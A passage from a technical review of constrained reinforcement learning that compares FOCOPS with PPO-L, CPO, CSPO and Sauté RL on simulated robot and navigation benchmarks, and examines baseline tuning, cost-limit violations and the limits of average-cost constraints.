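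FOCOPS ends slightly over the limit on two tasks, by 0.2% on HalfCheetah and 3% on Swimmer. In both cases the confidence interval for the cost includes the limit. TRPO-L exceeds the limit on four of the speed tasks, by between 5% and 17%. CPO is the only method whose mean cost is within the limit on all eight tasks, but its returns are lower as a result. On Humanoid, its cost is a fifth below the limit.

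Even when the mean cost is close to the limit, some of the ten trained policies can exceed it, which matters to anyone who trains only one agent. On Ant, the interval of ±1.08 for the mean cost implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 between seeds. If the costs follow a bell curve, roughly four in ten FOCOPS runs end above the limit, though few by more than 3%.

### Staying upright and going forward

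A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper found it unclear what the speed tasks optimise, because speed raises both the reward and the cost. The problem is clearest in HalfCheetah, where each unit of forward speed adds one unit of reward and one of cost, apart from the penalty for effort. The best policy therefore changes abruptly near ν = 1, as in the fast/slow example. Once the cost is at the limit, the return can hardly vary. The agent can increase it only by saving effort, avoiding moving backwards, or delaying its fastest running until late in the episode, when the cost counts for little.

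This makes HalfCheetah a poor test of whether an agent can find a safe way to do a task, since the only safe behaviour is to run more slowly. It is a better test of the rule for setting the multiplier ν, because a small error in ν can raise or lower the speed a lot. FOCOPS still ended within 0.2% of the limit.

On four of the other robots, much of the reward comes from not falling over. Humanoid gets 5 points for each step it stays upright, while forward motion at its speed limit adds only about 0.25 points per step. FOCOPS's return of 4,530 therefore means that the robot stayed up for roughly 900 of the 1,000 steps while barely moving, and PPO-L's return of 471 means that it fell after about 90. Falling ends the episode and stops cost from accumulating, so PPO-L met the limit comfortably because its robot fell early. Differences in return on this task reflect balance more than the trade-off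 between reward and cost.

On Hopper, FOCOPS agents trained for a million steps earned about as much reward as the unconstrained PPO agent, at half the cost. The limit may help with balance, since a slower hopper probably falls less often, which would make up for the lost speed.

Swimmer's results are odd in a different way, because only about an eighth of the agent's movement takes it forward. A return of 32 over 1,000 steps means a forward speed of about 0.03, while a discounted cost of 25 means an overall speed of about 0.25. The rest of the movement is wriggling from side to side. This would also explain why the agent starts training above its cost limit, as random wriggling already incurs a high cost.

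The circle tasks avoid most of these problems because the reward depends on running around the circle and the cost on leaving the strip. A robot can therefore lower its cost by changing its route without slowing down. FOCOPS's return is 52% higher than that of the next best method on Ant-Circle and 8% higher on Humanoid-Circle, and all four methods keep their cost below the limit or no more than 1% above it. The circle tasks give better evidence than the speed tasks that FOCOPS can handle a real trade-off, but two tasks with the same geometry are a small sample.

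Later benchmarks also limited speed but defined the cost differently. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* tasks assign a cost of 1 to each step above a threshold speed and 0 to each step below it.

### Trained policies in new episodes

Zhang and colleagues also measured evaluation returns. For each method, they took the seed with the highest return among those that ended training within the cost limit. They then ran that seed's policy for ten episodes on each of ten new random seeds, which were the same for every method. FOCOPS had the highest return on all the speed tasks except Hopper.

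Its costs, however, were over the limit on three of them:

| Task | Limit | FOCOPS cost in new episodes | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 105.2 | 2% |
| HalfCheetah | 152.0 | 158.4 | 4% |
| Humanoid | 20.1 | 21.6 | 7% |

The way the policies were chosen makes such an excess likely. Faster robots usually earn higher returns, so picking the highest return among the runs that met the limit favours those closest to it. Some of these will have met it by luck in their last 100 training episodes and will tend to exceed it in new ones. In a more extreme case from the preprint, CPO's chosen policy for HalfCheetah met the limit at the end of training but exceeded it by 29% in new episodes.

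Zhang and colleagues present evaluation on new random seeds as a test of generalisation, like the use of separate test data in supervised learning. In these simulators, changing the seed mainly changes small random shifts in the starting pose and the random choice of actions. The robot, the ground and the constraint limit stay the same. The test therefore shows how reliable the training figures are, but not how well a policy would perform with a heavier robot or on a slippery floor.

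### Changing the settings

To test how much the results depend on tuning, Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature λ and the cap ν_max on the speed tasks, training for a million steps each time. They divided returns and costs by those of the unconstrained PPO agent, which puts the cost limit at 0.50.

A high cap on ν seems safer than a low one. Removing the cap lowered the average return by only 0.3% compared with the chosen value of 2, but a cap of 1 was too low for some robots, and the cost rose to 0.61 on HalfCheetah and 0.62 on Swimmer. If the right multiplier for HalfCheetah is close to 1, a cap of 1 keeps ν from rising enough to bring the speed back down after an overshoot.

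The temperature λ matters more. Other values gave returns 7.4% lower on average than the chosen 1.5, and Zhang and colleagues describe the method as largely insensitive to this setting. The effect was larger on some robots. Raising λ to 5 reduced the return on Walker2d from 0.87 to 0.57. In the preprint, which allowed larger updates, the return on Ant fell from 0.81 at λ = 0.5 to 0.24 at λ = 4. The average cost over the six robots stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 throughout that sweep. This fits the algorithm's design, in which ν rather than λ holds the cost at the limit.

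The values of λ and ν_max come from sweeps on the same speed tasks as the main results, so those results show how FOCOPS performs when tuned for those tasks.

On the speed tasks, FOCOPS learned policies that met each of three cost limits, set at 25%, 50% and 75% of the unconstrained agent's cost. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat this test with the other algorithms, so the results don't show whether FOCOPS would keep its lead in return at a stricter or looser limit.

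### How strong was the PPO-L baseline?

The same appendix contains sweeps of ν_max for PPO-L and TRPO-L, and the PPO-L figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. In the appendix, PPO-L achieved 73% of the unconstrained agent's return on Humanoid, compared with 87% for FOCOPS. In the main table, PPO-L scored 471 on Humanoid, about a tenth of FOCOPS's 4,530.

The next table gives FOCOPS's return as a multiple of PPO-L's in both sets of experiments, using the cap that Zhang and colleagues chose for each method. Taking the ratio cancels the division by the unconstrained agent's return.

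| Task | Main results | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.41 | 1.02 |
| Hopper | 1.36 | 1.03 |
| Humanoid | 9.61 | 1.19 |
| Swimmer | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Walker2d | 1.20 | 1.13 |

A difference in training length most likely explains why the Humanoid results in the sweep and the main table disagree. If PPO-L's score of 0.73 in the sweep corresponds to roughly the same 471 points as in the main table, the unconstrained agent had about 645 points after a million training steps, and FOCOPS had about 560. All of these robots would have been falling over within about 120 steps of starting an episode, which is common for Humanoid so early in training. If the main runs were longer, FOCOPS, TRPO-L and CPO could have learned to stay up while PPO-L did not. If the main runs also stopped at a million training steps, FOCOPS's scores would imply about 5,200 points for the unconstrained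 agent and about 3,800 for PPO-L, eight times PPO-L's result in the main table.

FOCOPS's costs on Ant also suggest that the main runs were longer. In the sweep, it exceeded the limit by about 10% at almost every cap setting, including no cap, but in the main results it ended just below the limit. A slowly rising multiplier would take longer to bring the cost down.

But training length does not explain the HalfCheetah results well. PPO-L was close to the cost limit in both experiments, and return on this task depends almost entirely on speed, so extra training has little to improve. Yet FOCOPS's lead was 2% in one experiment and 41% in the other. Unlucky seeds may account for some of this difference, as PPO-L's confidence intervals in the main table are wide.

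The sweep shows how much PPO-L varied between runs. On Humanoid, its return was 0.73 for every cap from 1 to 10, which suggests that ν never reached 1. Removing the cap should then have changed nothing, but the return without a cap was 0.55. The only apparent reason for the drop is that these were different runs.

PPO-L's results also changed more than those of the other methods between the two versions of the paper. In the preprint, PPO-L nearly always failed unless ν_max was exactly 2. At the other caps its average return was between 0.12 and 0.18, and on HalfCheetah its return was negative even though it moved faster than the unconstrained agent. This looks more like a fault in the code or settings than the effect of a badly chosen cap. In the conference version, PPO-L's average return was between 0.55 and 0.66 at every cap. The TRPO-L figures are the same in both versions, apart from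 rounding.

These discrepancies weaken the claim that PPO-L's performance "deteriorates drastically" on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. In the sweeps, PPO-L was within 4% of FOCOPS on Ant and HalfCheetah. Averaged over all six robots, FOCOPS had a return of 0.73 and PPO-L 0.66, a lead of about 11% at nearly the same cost. This is a more cautious estimate of FOCOPS's advantage after a million steps than the 36% to 42% in the main results for Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

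The leads over TRPO-L and CPO do not depend on this baseline. TRPO-L was the strongest rival on Ant and Humanoid in the main results, and FOCOPS beat it by 15% and 12%. In the sweeps, FOCOPS also beat TRPO-L on five of the six robots, with HalfCheetah again the exception.

The code page, *Implementation for First Order Constraint Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS)*, uses the Humanoid speed limit as its example, so others can rerun at least the FOCOPS runs in the most doubtful comparison.

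## How FOCOPS and its rivals fare on later benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks, cost limits and settings for their own experiments. Other groups have since run FOCOPS on shared benchmarks, usually as a baseline for a newer method, and it has done less well. In the most informative comparison, published in 2026, Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO against eleven other algorithms, including FOCOPS. FOCOPS beat CSPO on HalfCheetah, but on several other tasks it exceeded the cost limit and earned less reward than PPO-L, which it had beaten in 2020.

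### Shared tasks and a common limit

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019. Its robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes, and they incur a cost when they enter a hazardous area or touch something they should avoid. In the designers' tests, which predate FOCOPS, Lagrangian methods kept costs closer to the limit than CPO did.

Safety-Gymnasium followed in 2023. It runs on the MuJoCo simulator and extends Safety Gym with standardised CMDP tasks, according to *KFCPO* (2025), which uses it to test a new second-order method. Some of Safety-Gymnasium's developers also built the OmniSafe algorithm library, which contains ready-made versions of FOCOPS, CPO, PPO-L and many others. GUARD, another benchmark from 2023, has its own tasks and implementations, so its scores are not comparable with those from OmniSafe.

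Most recent comparisons use two families of Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot earns reward for reaching its targets and incurs a cost for entering unsafe regions. In the velocity tasks, MuJoCo robots earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost of 1 for each step above a threshold speed. The usual limit for both families is an undiscounted total cost of 25 per episode. A velocity episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that completes all of them can exceed the threshold on at most 2.5% of its steps and stay within the limit.

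This cost differs a good deal from the one in the original FOCOPS experiments, which was the speed itself. Suppose the threshold is 3. A robot that runs steadily at 2.9 has a cost of 0, while one that runs at 2 for half the episode and 3.8 for the other half covers the same distance but has a cost of 500. If cost were equal to speed, both would have an undiscounted total of 2,900.

Because the cost counts fast steps, an agent also gains little by using its allowance. With a speed threshold of 3, running 25 steps at twice that speed would add only 2.5% to the distance covered, so an agent that ends with a cost of 5 instead of 25 gives up very little. The best policy therefore runs just below the threshold, and the hard part is holding that speed while choosing actions at random. An agent loses more by leaving allowance unused on navigation tasks, where Spoor and colleagues found that return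 rises almost linearly with cost.

### Twelve algorithms on nine tasks

Belouadah and colleagues used five velocity tasks (Ant, Humanoid, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Swimmer) and four navigation tasks, in which a simple "point" robot or a car must reach goals or press buttons. They ran every algorithm in OmniSafe for ten million steps with five seeds.

Besides CSPO and FOCOPS, the field included PPO-L, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, CUP, CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO. The other four algorithms add a penalty to the objective in different ways:

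- P3O adds a fixed weight times the excess cost, and nothing when the policy is within the limit. Any weight at least as large as the optimal multiplier leaves the constrained optimum unchanged, but a large weight also amplifies the noise in the cost gradient. The comparison used a weight of 20.
- IPO adds a logarithmic barrier that falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit from below. It needs a feasible policy to start from.
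- EPO mixes a linear and a quadratic penalty on the excess, and a separate network learns how to shape it.
- APPO combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty, which gives an effective multiplier of max(0, ν + σ(J_C − b)). With σ = 0.2, as in the comparison, and ν = 1, this is 0 at a cost of 20, 1 at the limit of 25 and 2 at a cost of 30. The agent therefore starts to pay for cost before it reaches the limit.

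The scores are interquartile means over the last 100 training epochs of 20,000 steps each. An interquartile mean averages only the middle half of the results, so one lucky run has less effect on the returns. It is a questionable choice for costs because it can also hide a run with a high cost. If four runs end at a cost of 24 and one ends at 60, the ordinary mean is about 31, while the mean of the middle three runs is 24.

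The table gives the return on five of the nine tasks, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | FOCOPS | PPO-L | PID | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2871 (20.3) | 1841 (24.6) | 2798 (24.2) | 2749 (15.3) | 2008 (15.5) |
| Humanoid | 5296 (26.7) | 6415 (25.5) | 6417 (26.4) | 5451 (15.9) | 6497 (18.0) |
| Swimmer | 49.5 (30.2) | 64.3 (30.5) | 67.1 (24.7) | 68.2 (16.5) | 91.4 (4.8) |
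| Car, goal | 20.8 (31.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 23.1 (28.3) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| Point, goal | 15.6 (30.8) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 19.3 (24.8) | 23.8 (23.7) |

On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS achieved 43% more reward than CSPO and 56% more than PPO-L while staying within the limit. Its 95% confidence interval was ±74, while both of theirs exceeded ±400. Most FOCOPS runs probably learned a gait close to the permitted speed, while some of the other methods' runs converged to a slower one. FOCOPS's lead over PID and C-TRPO was within the margin of error, and C-TRPO had a lower cost.

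FOCOPS exceeded the limit on the other four tasks. On Humanoid it did so by 7%, and the confidence interval for the cost included the limit of 25. On Swimmer and the two goal tasks it exceeded the limit by 21% to 24%, and the intervals lay above the limit. The extra cost did not bring extra reward. On the car's goal task, PPO-L earned a third more reward than FOCOPS at a lower cost, and on the point robot's goal task it earned 40% more while meeting the limit.

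On Humanoid, PPO-L leads FOCOPS by 21%. This reverses the most striking result of 2020, when FOCOPS had a return of 4,530 and PPO-L only 471. With the usual Humanoid reward of 5 per step for staying upright, a return of 6,415 means that PPO-L's robot stayed up for most of the episode and walked. Its earlier falls were therefore not inherent in the algorithm. This fits the suspicion that the PPO-L baseline in the original main results was weak or undertrained.

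In the original FOCOPS experiments, CPO was the only method with a mean cost within the limit on all eight tasks, but in the 2026 comparison its cost was 28.1 on Hopper, 27.4 and 26.9 on the two goal tasks, and 33.3 on the task where the car had to press buttons. PID control did well on the velocity tasks but earned less than a third of PPO-L's return on the goal tasks, so an algorithm's rank on one family of tasks is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

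CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks, and Belouadah and colleagues state on their conference poster that it had the highest return within the limit on most of them. The poster compares CSPO with the best baseline on six tasks but leaves out HalfCheetah, where FOCOPS, PID, C-TRPO and EPO all had higher returns within the limit. For Hopper, the poster lists the best baseline return as 1,559, but the paper's table lists C-TRPO at 1,597 with a cost of 23.2. CSPO's return of 1,692 is still higher, though by a smaller margin than on the poster.

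Some of these rankings could also change if the cut-off at 25 were less strict. On Humanoid, PPO-L's cost of 25.5 disqualifies it, although its confidence interval includes the limit. On the car's goal task, PPO-L earned slightly more reward than CSPO at a cost of 26.8, so the two would be nearly tied for someone who could tolerate a 7% excess.

### How long a violation lasts

Belouadah and colleagues define their three measures of behaviour during training as follows:

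- Violation frequency is the share of epochs in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit. It ignores the first 30% of training, when most agents are still learning the task.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.
- Reward preservation is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it. A value of 0.9 means that the agent lost a tenth of its return.

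For individual algorithms, the paper's appendix lists the number of violations instead of their frequency. This must be the number of epochs with a violation, not the number of separate violations. On the point robot's goal task, FOCOPS has a count of 214.5 and an average time to safety of 21.5 epochs, and 214 separate violations of that length would not fit into a 500-epoch training run.

| Task | Time to safety: FOCOPS | PPO-L | CSPO | Epochs over limit: FOCOPS | PPO-L | CSPO | Reward preserved: FOCOPS |
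|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 21.5 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 215 | 112 | 66 | 0.99 |
| Point, buttons | 9.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 130 | 83 | 104 | 1.00 |
| Car, goal | 39.5 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 201 | 141 | 117 | 1.03 |
| Car, buttons | 11.4 | 11.8 | 4.5 | 210 | 214 | 116 | 0.80 |
| Ant | 24.0 | 14.0 | 5.2 | 150 | 122 | 123 | 1.03 |
| Humanoid | 8.1 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 79 | 140 | 101 | 1.03 |
| HalfCheetah | 35.7 | 26.3 | 8.2 | 117 | 110 | 40 | 1.02 |
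| Hopper | 14.1 | 20.7 | 2.3 | 111 | 83 | 13 | 1.00 |
| Swimmer | 77.5 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 50 | 28 | 20 | 1.01 |

FOCOPS took longer than PPO-L to recover on six tasks and longer than CSPO on all nine. Its median recovery time across the tasks was 21.5 epochs, or 430,000 steps of unsafe behaviour per violation. The HalfCheetah result looks less impressive given that the agent spent 117 epochs over the limit before reaching a good final policy.

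Dividing the epochs over the limit by the time to safety gives a rough number of separate violations, which on the car's goal task is about 5 for FOCOPS and 28 for CSPO. FOCOPS crossed the limit less often than CSPO but stayed above it longer each time. The two patterns can produce a similar average cost. On a real robot, someone who can stop training at the first violation might prefer the rare, long violations, while someone who has to let training run would prefer the short ones.

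Several of these averages are unreliable. On the car's goal task and on Swimmer, the standard deviation of FOCOPS's time to safety is about as large as the mean, so a few very long violations probably dominate the mean. The Swimmer figures are also inconsistent, since the average violation of 77.5 epochs is longer than the 50 epochs spent over the limit, though the two columns may cover different parts of training. The definition also leaves out any violation still under way when training stops. This would make the results look better for methods that end above the limit, which FOCOPS did on the goal tasks.

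Reward preservation has a different weakness, which is that a slow recovery can improve the score by giving the agent more time to learn. FOCOPS scores above 1 on six tasks, meaning that its return was higher after the recovery than before the violation, but on Ant an average recovery took 24 epochs, or 480,000 steps. On the task where the car has to press buttons, returns are so close to zero that the ratio means little. CSPO's return there was 0.70, with a confidence interval of ±0.32.

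CSPO performed well but was not always the best. Its clearest advantage was that its violations were short, though APPO recovered faster on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. CSPO spent as many epochs over the limit as PPO-L on Ant, and more than PPO-L when the point robot had to press buttons.

### Whether the settings held FOCOPS back

The slow recovery may not be inherent to FOCOPS. Running every algorithm in one library removes many implementation differences, but the settings can still differ from those a method was originally tuned for.

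The multiplier is the most likely cause. In the original algorithm, ν rises by 0.01 times the excess cost after every 2,048 steps. Belouadah and colleagues also list 0.01 for FOCOPS, but the number may play a different role. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used OmniSafe to study simulated driving in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. They note that their learning rate for the multiplier is a setting of Adam, a common optimiser, and not an additive step size. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the magnitude of the excess largely cancels out. In two of their runs, the first epoch's cost exceeded the limit by 45 and by 150, yet the multiplier rose from 0.001 to 0.036 in both.

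If the CSPO comparison also used Adam, the multiplier in its FOCOPS runs could move by only about 0.01 per epoch under a steady excess. It would then take about 100 epochs, or two million steps, to rise by 1. Under the original rule, a constant excess of 6 would raise it by 1 in 17 batches, or about 35,000 steps. So with the same listed learning rate, the multiplier may react more than fifty times as slowly under Adam.

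The recovery times fit this explanation. CUP had the same multiplier learning rate as FOCOPS, 0.01, while PPO-L had 0.035. Among the six methods with recovery times in the appendix, either FOCOPS or CUP was the slowest on seven of the nine tasks. This evidence is only circumstantial, because the two algorithms differ from PPO-L in other ways and nobody reran FOCOPS with the higher rate.

The CSPO comparison also started ν at 1 for FOCOPS but at 0.001 for PPO-L, CUP and CSPO, whereas Zhang and colleagues had started FOCOPS at 0. Belouadah and colleagues varied the starting value for CSPO and found that even 0.1 made the agent cautious early on and lowered its final return. Spoor and colleagues had seen a similar effect with fixed multipliers. A high starting value could explain part of FOCOPS's low return on the goal tasks, but not its excess cost.

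The excess could come from the cap on ν. Tetteh and Fleming list a maximum of 2 for FOCOPS and CUP in their OmniSafe runs, and no maximum for PPO-L. Zhang and colleagues had chosen this cap using speed-limit tasks. If the goal tasks need a larger ν, FOCOPS would stay over the limit however long it trained, while PPO-L could keep raising its penalty.

FOCOPS also made only an eighth as many policy updates per million steps with ten passes over the data, because its minibatches held 512 steps instead of the 64 that Zhang and colleagues used for the speed limits. Each batch still allowed slightly more updates (about 390 instead of 320) because it held almost ten times as much data. Training for ten million steps also makes up for much of the difference.

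CSPO's settings, by contrast, were chosen for these tasks. Its parameter α, the fraction of a violation that the algorithm is meant to correct at once, was 0.85 on the velocity tasks and 0.3 on the navigation tasks. Belouadah and colleagues also tested a rule that sets α automatically from the size of the violation. The rule kept costs at a similar level but did not consistently improve on the hand-picked values.

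The comparison tests FOCOPS with only one set of library settings, so the gap may be due as much to the multiplier's learning rate as to the closed-form update. This doesn't show that a well-tuned FOCOPS would match CSPO, although FOCOPS did beat CSPO on HalfCheetah despite these settings.

### When a low cost means that the car hardly moved

The driving study by Tetteh and Fleming shows that a cost figure can mean little on its own. They mainly wanted to test whether scores from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could warn a PPO-L agent of collisions. For part of this they used FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a racing car must follow a walled track past seven goals in turn. The easiest level has no obstacles and no cost for hitting the walls, so every algorithm has a cost of zero there. The two harder levels each have 200 road barriers, and each collision with a barrier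 or the track adds a cost of 1. The cost limit is 25.

On the hardest level, Tetteh and Fleming tested policies from 20 training runs in 1,000 episodes, and none reached even the first goal. Across six groups of runs, the average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance the car travelled. A car that barely moves hits few barriers, so a low cost on this level mainly shows that the agent did not attempt the task. Much of the correlation comes from the two most active groups. The other four travelled nearly equal distances, but their average costs still varied by a factor of 2.5.

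The costs at the end of training were as follows. The column on the right gives the standard deviation between seeds.

| Algorithm | Average cost on the hardest level | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 269.2 | 20.7 |
| PPO-L, first group of settings | 55.8 | 35.7 |
| CPO | 36.1 | 16.4 |
| PPO with PID control | 22.8 | 6.7 |
| PPO-L, second group of settings | 20.9 | 5.5 |

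PPO-L appears twice among the constrained methods, and its first group of runs did worst while its second did best. The second group used different seeds, made 40 passes over each batch of data instead of 10, and started ν at 0.001 instead of 0. With two or three runs per group, chance may account for some of the gap. But a researcher could have truthfully reported that a new method beats PPO-L by using the first group as the baseline, and would have found little or no advantage over the second. Tetteh and Fleming found this reversal when they compared their own method with both groups, and concluded that the task could not show which method was safer.

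The limit is much stricter here than in the original FOCOPS experiments. Zhang and colleagues set it at half the cost of an unconstrained agent, whereas the limit of 25 on this track is 9% of an unconstrained agent's cost. A method that balances reward and cost well at a moderate limit may find no useful policy at such a strict one, at least within a million steps. Tests at several limits could show whether a method does poorly in general or only at strict limits, but Zhang and colleagues ran them only for FOCOPS, and Belouadah and colleagues only for CSPO.

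How cost is measured also matters. During training the agent chooses its actions at random, while Tetteh and Fleming evaluated the finished policies with deterministic actions. Two versions of their method differed by 9.7 in average cost at the end of training (30.5 against 40.2), but by only 2.8 in evaluation (36.8 against 39.6). The same problem affects comparisons between FOCOPS and its rivals when one paper reports costs from training and another reports costs from test episodes.

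### Few seeds and noisy runs

Three runs per method provide only weak evidence, even if every run of one method has a lower cost than every run of the other. That split would occur by chance 1 time in 20, so an exact one-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.05. With five runs each, as in the CSPO comparison, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 252. That is enough to detect a consistent difference on one task, but tables with nine tasks and twelve methods involve many comparisons, any of which could differ by chance.

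Tetteh and Fleming also measured how much results vary when training is repeated. On MetaDrive, a driving simulator with other traffic, they trained two sets of agents with the same configuration and, for four of the runs, the same seeds. On the hardest setting, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 differed by 8.2 percentage points between the two full sets, and by 11.5 points between the runs with shared seeds. Their method improved on PPO-L by 12.2 points on that setting. The confidence interval over ten seeds excluded zero, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

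The original FOCOPS comparison used ten seeds, more than most later comparisons, and several of FOCOPS's leads were well outside the margin of error. Using more seeds reduces the influence of chance but doesn't correct for unsuitable baseline settings, which handicap every seed equally. This is why FOCOPS could have narrow intervals and a large lead over PPO-L on Humanoid in the 2020 paper, yet trail PPO-L in a later study.

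### Baselines in other people's papers

Almost all of these comparisons come from researchers introducing a new method. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their first-order method beats its baselines in both return and constraint satisfaction on most tasks. Belouadah and colleagues make a similar claim for CSPO, as Zhang and colleagues did earlier for FOCOPS. These claims can all be accurate because each depends on the choice of tasks and rivals. Researchers also spend months tuning their own method and usually have little time to tune a dozen others as carefully.

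Training length can also favour one method over another. *KFCPO* trains for one million steps and averages results over the last ten epochs. Belouadah and colleagues train for ten million steps and count violations only after the first three million, so the entire KFCPO experiment would fall within the period they treat as early learning. A method that learns fast but later oscillates would look good in the first study and bad in the second. In one KFCPO result, CPO earned the highest reward but had an average cost of 28.05, over the limit, while KFCPO's cost was 21.46. The study did not include FOCOPS as a baseline, so it offers no direct evidence about that method.

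The abbreviation PCPO in these tables can refer to two different methods. The older one is a projection-based algorithm. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the newer one. It criticises Lagrangian methods for acting only after a constraint is violated and proposes a penalty that starts earlier.

Some newer methods also start with information that FOCOPS does not have. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model of the robot's dynamics on recorded data. A TRPO policy then proposes actions, and a safety filter corrects them before the robot carries them out. The filter uses a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the predicted h at the next step at or above (1 − α) times its current value.

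For a speed limit of 3, h could be 3 minus the current speed. At a speed of 2, h is 1. With α = 0.2, h must be at least 0.8 on the next step, so the robot can speed up to at most 2.2. The closer it gets to the limit, the less it can speed up per step. If no action satisfies the condition, the filter allows a small violation at a high penalty.

The filter also includes a margin for errors in the learned model, but the printed formula subtracts this margin from the predicted state. For a speed limit, this makes the predicted speed too low and the filter too lenient. Subtracting the margin from h instead would make the filter cautious in every case.

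Narava and colleagues report significantly fewer violations than existing methods on Safety-Gymnasium, with comparable returns. The reduction is plausible because the filter acts before a violation instead of after a batch of them. But the method needs a dataset that covers the relevant states and a designer who can specify h. FOCOPS needs neither, so a difference in violations would not show which learning algorithm is better. A fair comparison would at least have to account for the effort of collecting the data.

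There is less evidence on off-policy algorithms, which reuse data from older policies and therefore often need fewer steps. FOCOPS, PPO-L and CPO are all on-policy, so they discard each batch after the update. The ADRC experiments allow a partial comparison because they applied the same multiplier rule to both kinds of algorithm. On the racing-car task, the off-policy methods DDPG and TD3 spent more time over the limit than PPO and TRPO, while on the box-pushing task only TRPO had a clear lead. On-policy training therefore had an advantage in staying within the limit, at least on these two tasks and with that rule. The experiments did not include FOCOPS, and time over the limit does not measure how much reward each method earned per step of data.

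## What a limit on average cost does not guarantee

The benchmark tables list average costs, and a policy whose average is under the limit counts as safe. A designer might want any of four things from a safe agent:

- The finished policy has a low average cost.
- The cost stays low throughout training.
- Nearly every episode has a low cost.
- The agent never enters a forbidden state.

The CMDP constraint, J_C(π) ≤ b, limits only the average cost of the policy that solves the problem. It does not apply to the policies the agent runs while learning, so the CSPO comparison had to measure violation frequency and recovery time separately. It also does not limit how much cost varies between episodes. A low cost in nearly every episode does not guarantee a low average either. For example, a policy that has zero cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the rest averages 50, twice the usual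 limit of 25.

### How one average can hide ten bad episodes

Suppose a trained policy runs for 100 episodes under a limit of 25. In 90 of them the cost is 0, and in the other 10 it is 250. The average is 25, so the policy is feasible, as is a policy that costs 25 in every episode. The multiplier rule of PPO-L and FOCOPS depends only on J_C − b, which is zero in both cases, so ν does not change.

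When costs cannot be negative, a limit on the average does restrict the worst episodes a little. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) shows that under a limit of b, the worst fraction ε of episodes can cost at most b/ε on average. With a limit of 25, the worst tenth can average at most 250, so the example is the extreme case. In the velocity tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, where a step costs at most 1, the same cost limit allows one in 40 episodes of 1,000 steps to break the speed limit at every step.

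Such unevenness can be optimal, because all starting states share one limit. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) designed a double pendulum task in which doing well tends to incur cost. Agents trained with TRPO-L and CPO learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but some episodes resembled those of an unconstrained agent.

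Choosing actions at random makes costs vary more from episode to episode. In the fast/slow example with episodes of 100 steps, no discounting and a cost limit of 100, the best stationary policy chooses fast or slow with equal probability at each step. Its cost averages 100 but exceeds 100 in 46% of episodes. An agent that tracks its accumulated cost can go fast for 50 steps and slow for the other 50, which gives the same expected return of 200 and costs exactly 100 every time.

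### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sootla and colleagues give the agent this memory by adding a variable z to the state, which holds the unspent share of the cost budget. It starts each episode at 1, and after every step

z′ = z − C(s, a)/b.

The general formula also allows discounted costs, but the experiments did not discount them. With a budget of b = 25, an agent that has incurred a cost of 20 has a fifth of its budget left, so z = 0.2. The agent receives its normal reward while z is at least 0, and a reward of −n on every step after z falls below 0. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy π(a|s, z) without a Lagrange multiplier. If n is infinite and some policy always avoids the penalty, the optimal policy stays within the budget with probability 1.

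In practice, n has to be finite. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but the number rose again at values of 10,000 and above. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems.

They also tested the method on Car Goal, a Safety Gym task in which a simulated car starts at a random position and must reach a goal near a hazardous area. Each step inside the area adds to the cost. The budget was the average cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent, about 20. The quantile columns below give the cost that 90% or 99% of episodes did not exceed.

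| Algorithm | Task score | Average cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| TRPO-L | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with PID control | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| TRPO-L with a limit on the worst 1% | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

TRPO-L, CPO and PID control kept 98% of the unconstrained agent's score and kept average cost within the budget, but a tenth of their episodes had a cost of about 50 or more. Sauté TRPO kept 95% of the score, and at least 99% of its episodes had zero cost.

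This comparison probably overstates the weakness of the average-cost methods. The unconstrained agent already had an average cost equal to the budget, so TRPO-L had almost nothing to enforce. A limit of 1 would have tested whether TRPO-L too could learn to avoid the hazard. Sootla and colleagues also tuned Sauté TRPO for the Safety Gym tasks but left TRPO-L and CPO at their default settings.

Sauté TRPO may also have exceeded the budget in some episodes, despite the zeros in the last row. If 99% of episodes cost nothing and the average is 0.22, the remaining 1% cost about 22 on average, which is over the budget. These figures come from training data, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address violations during training.

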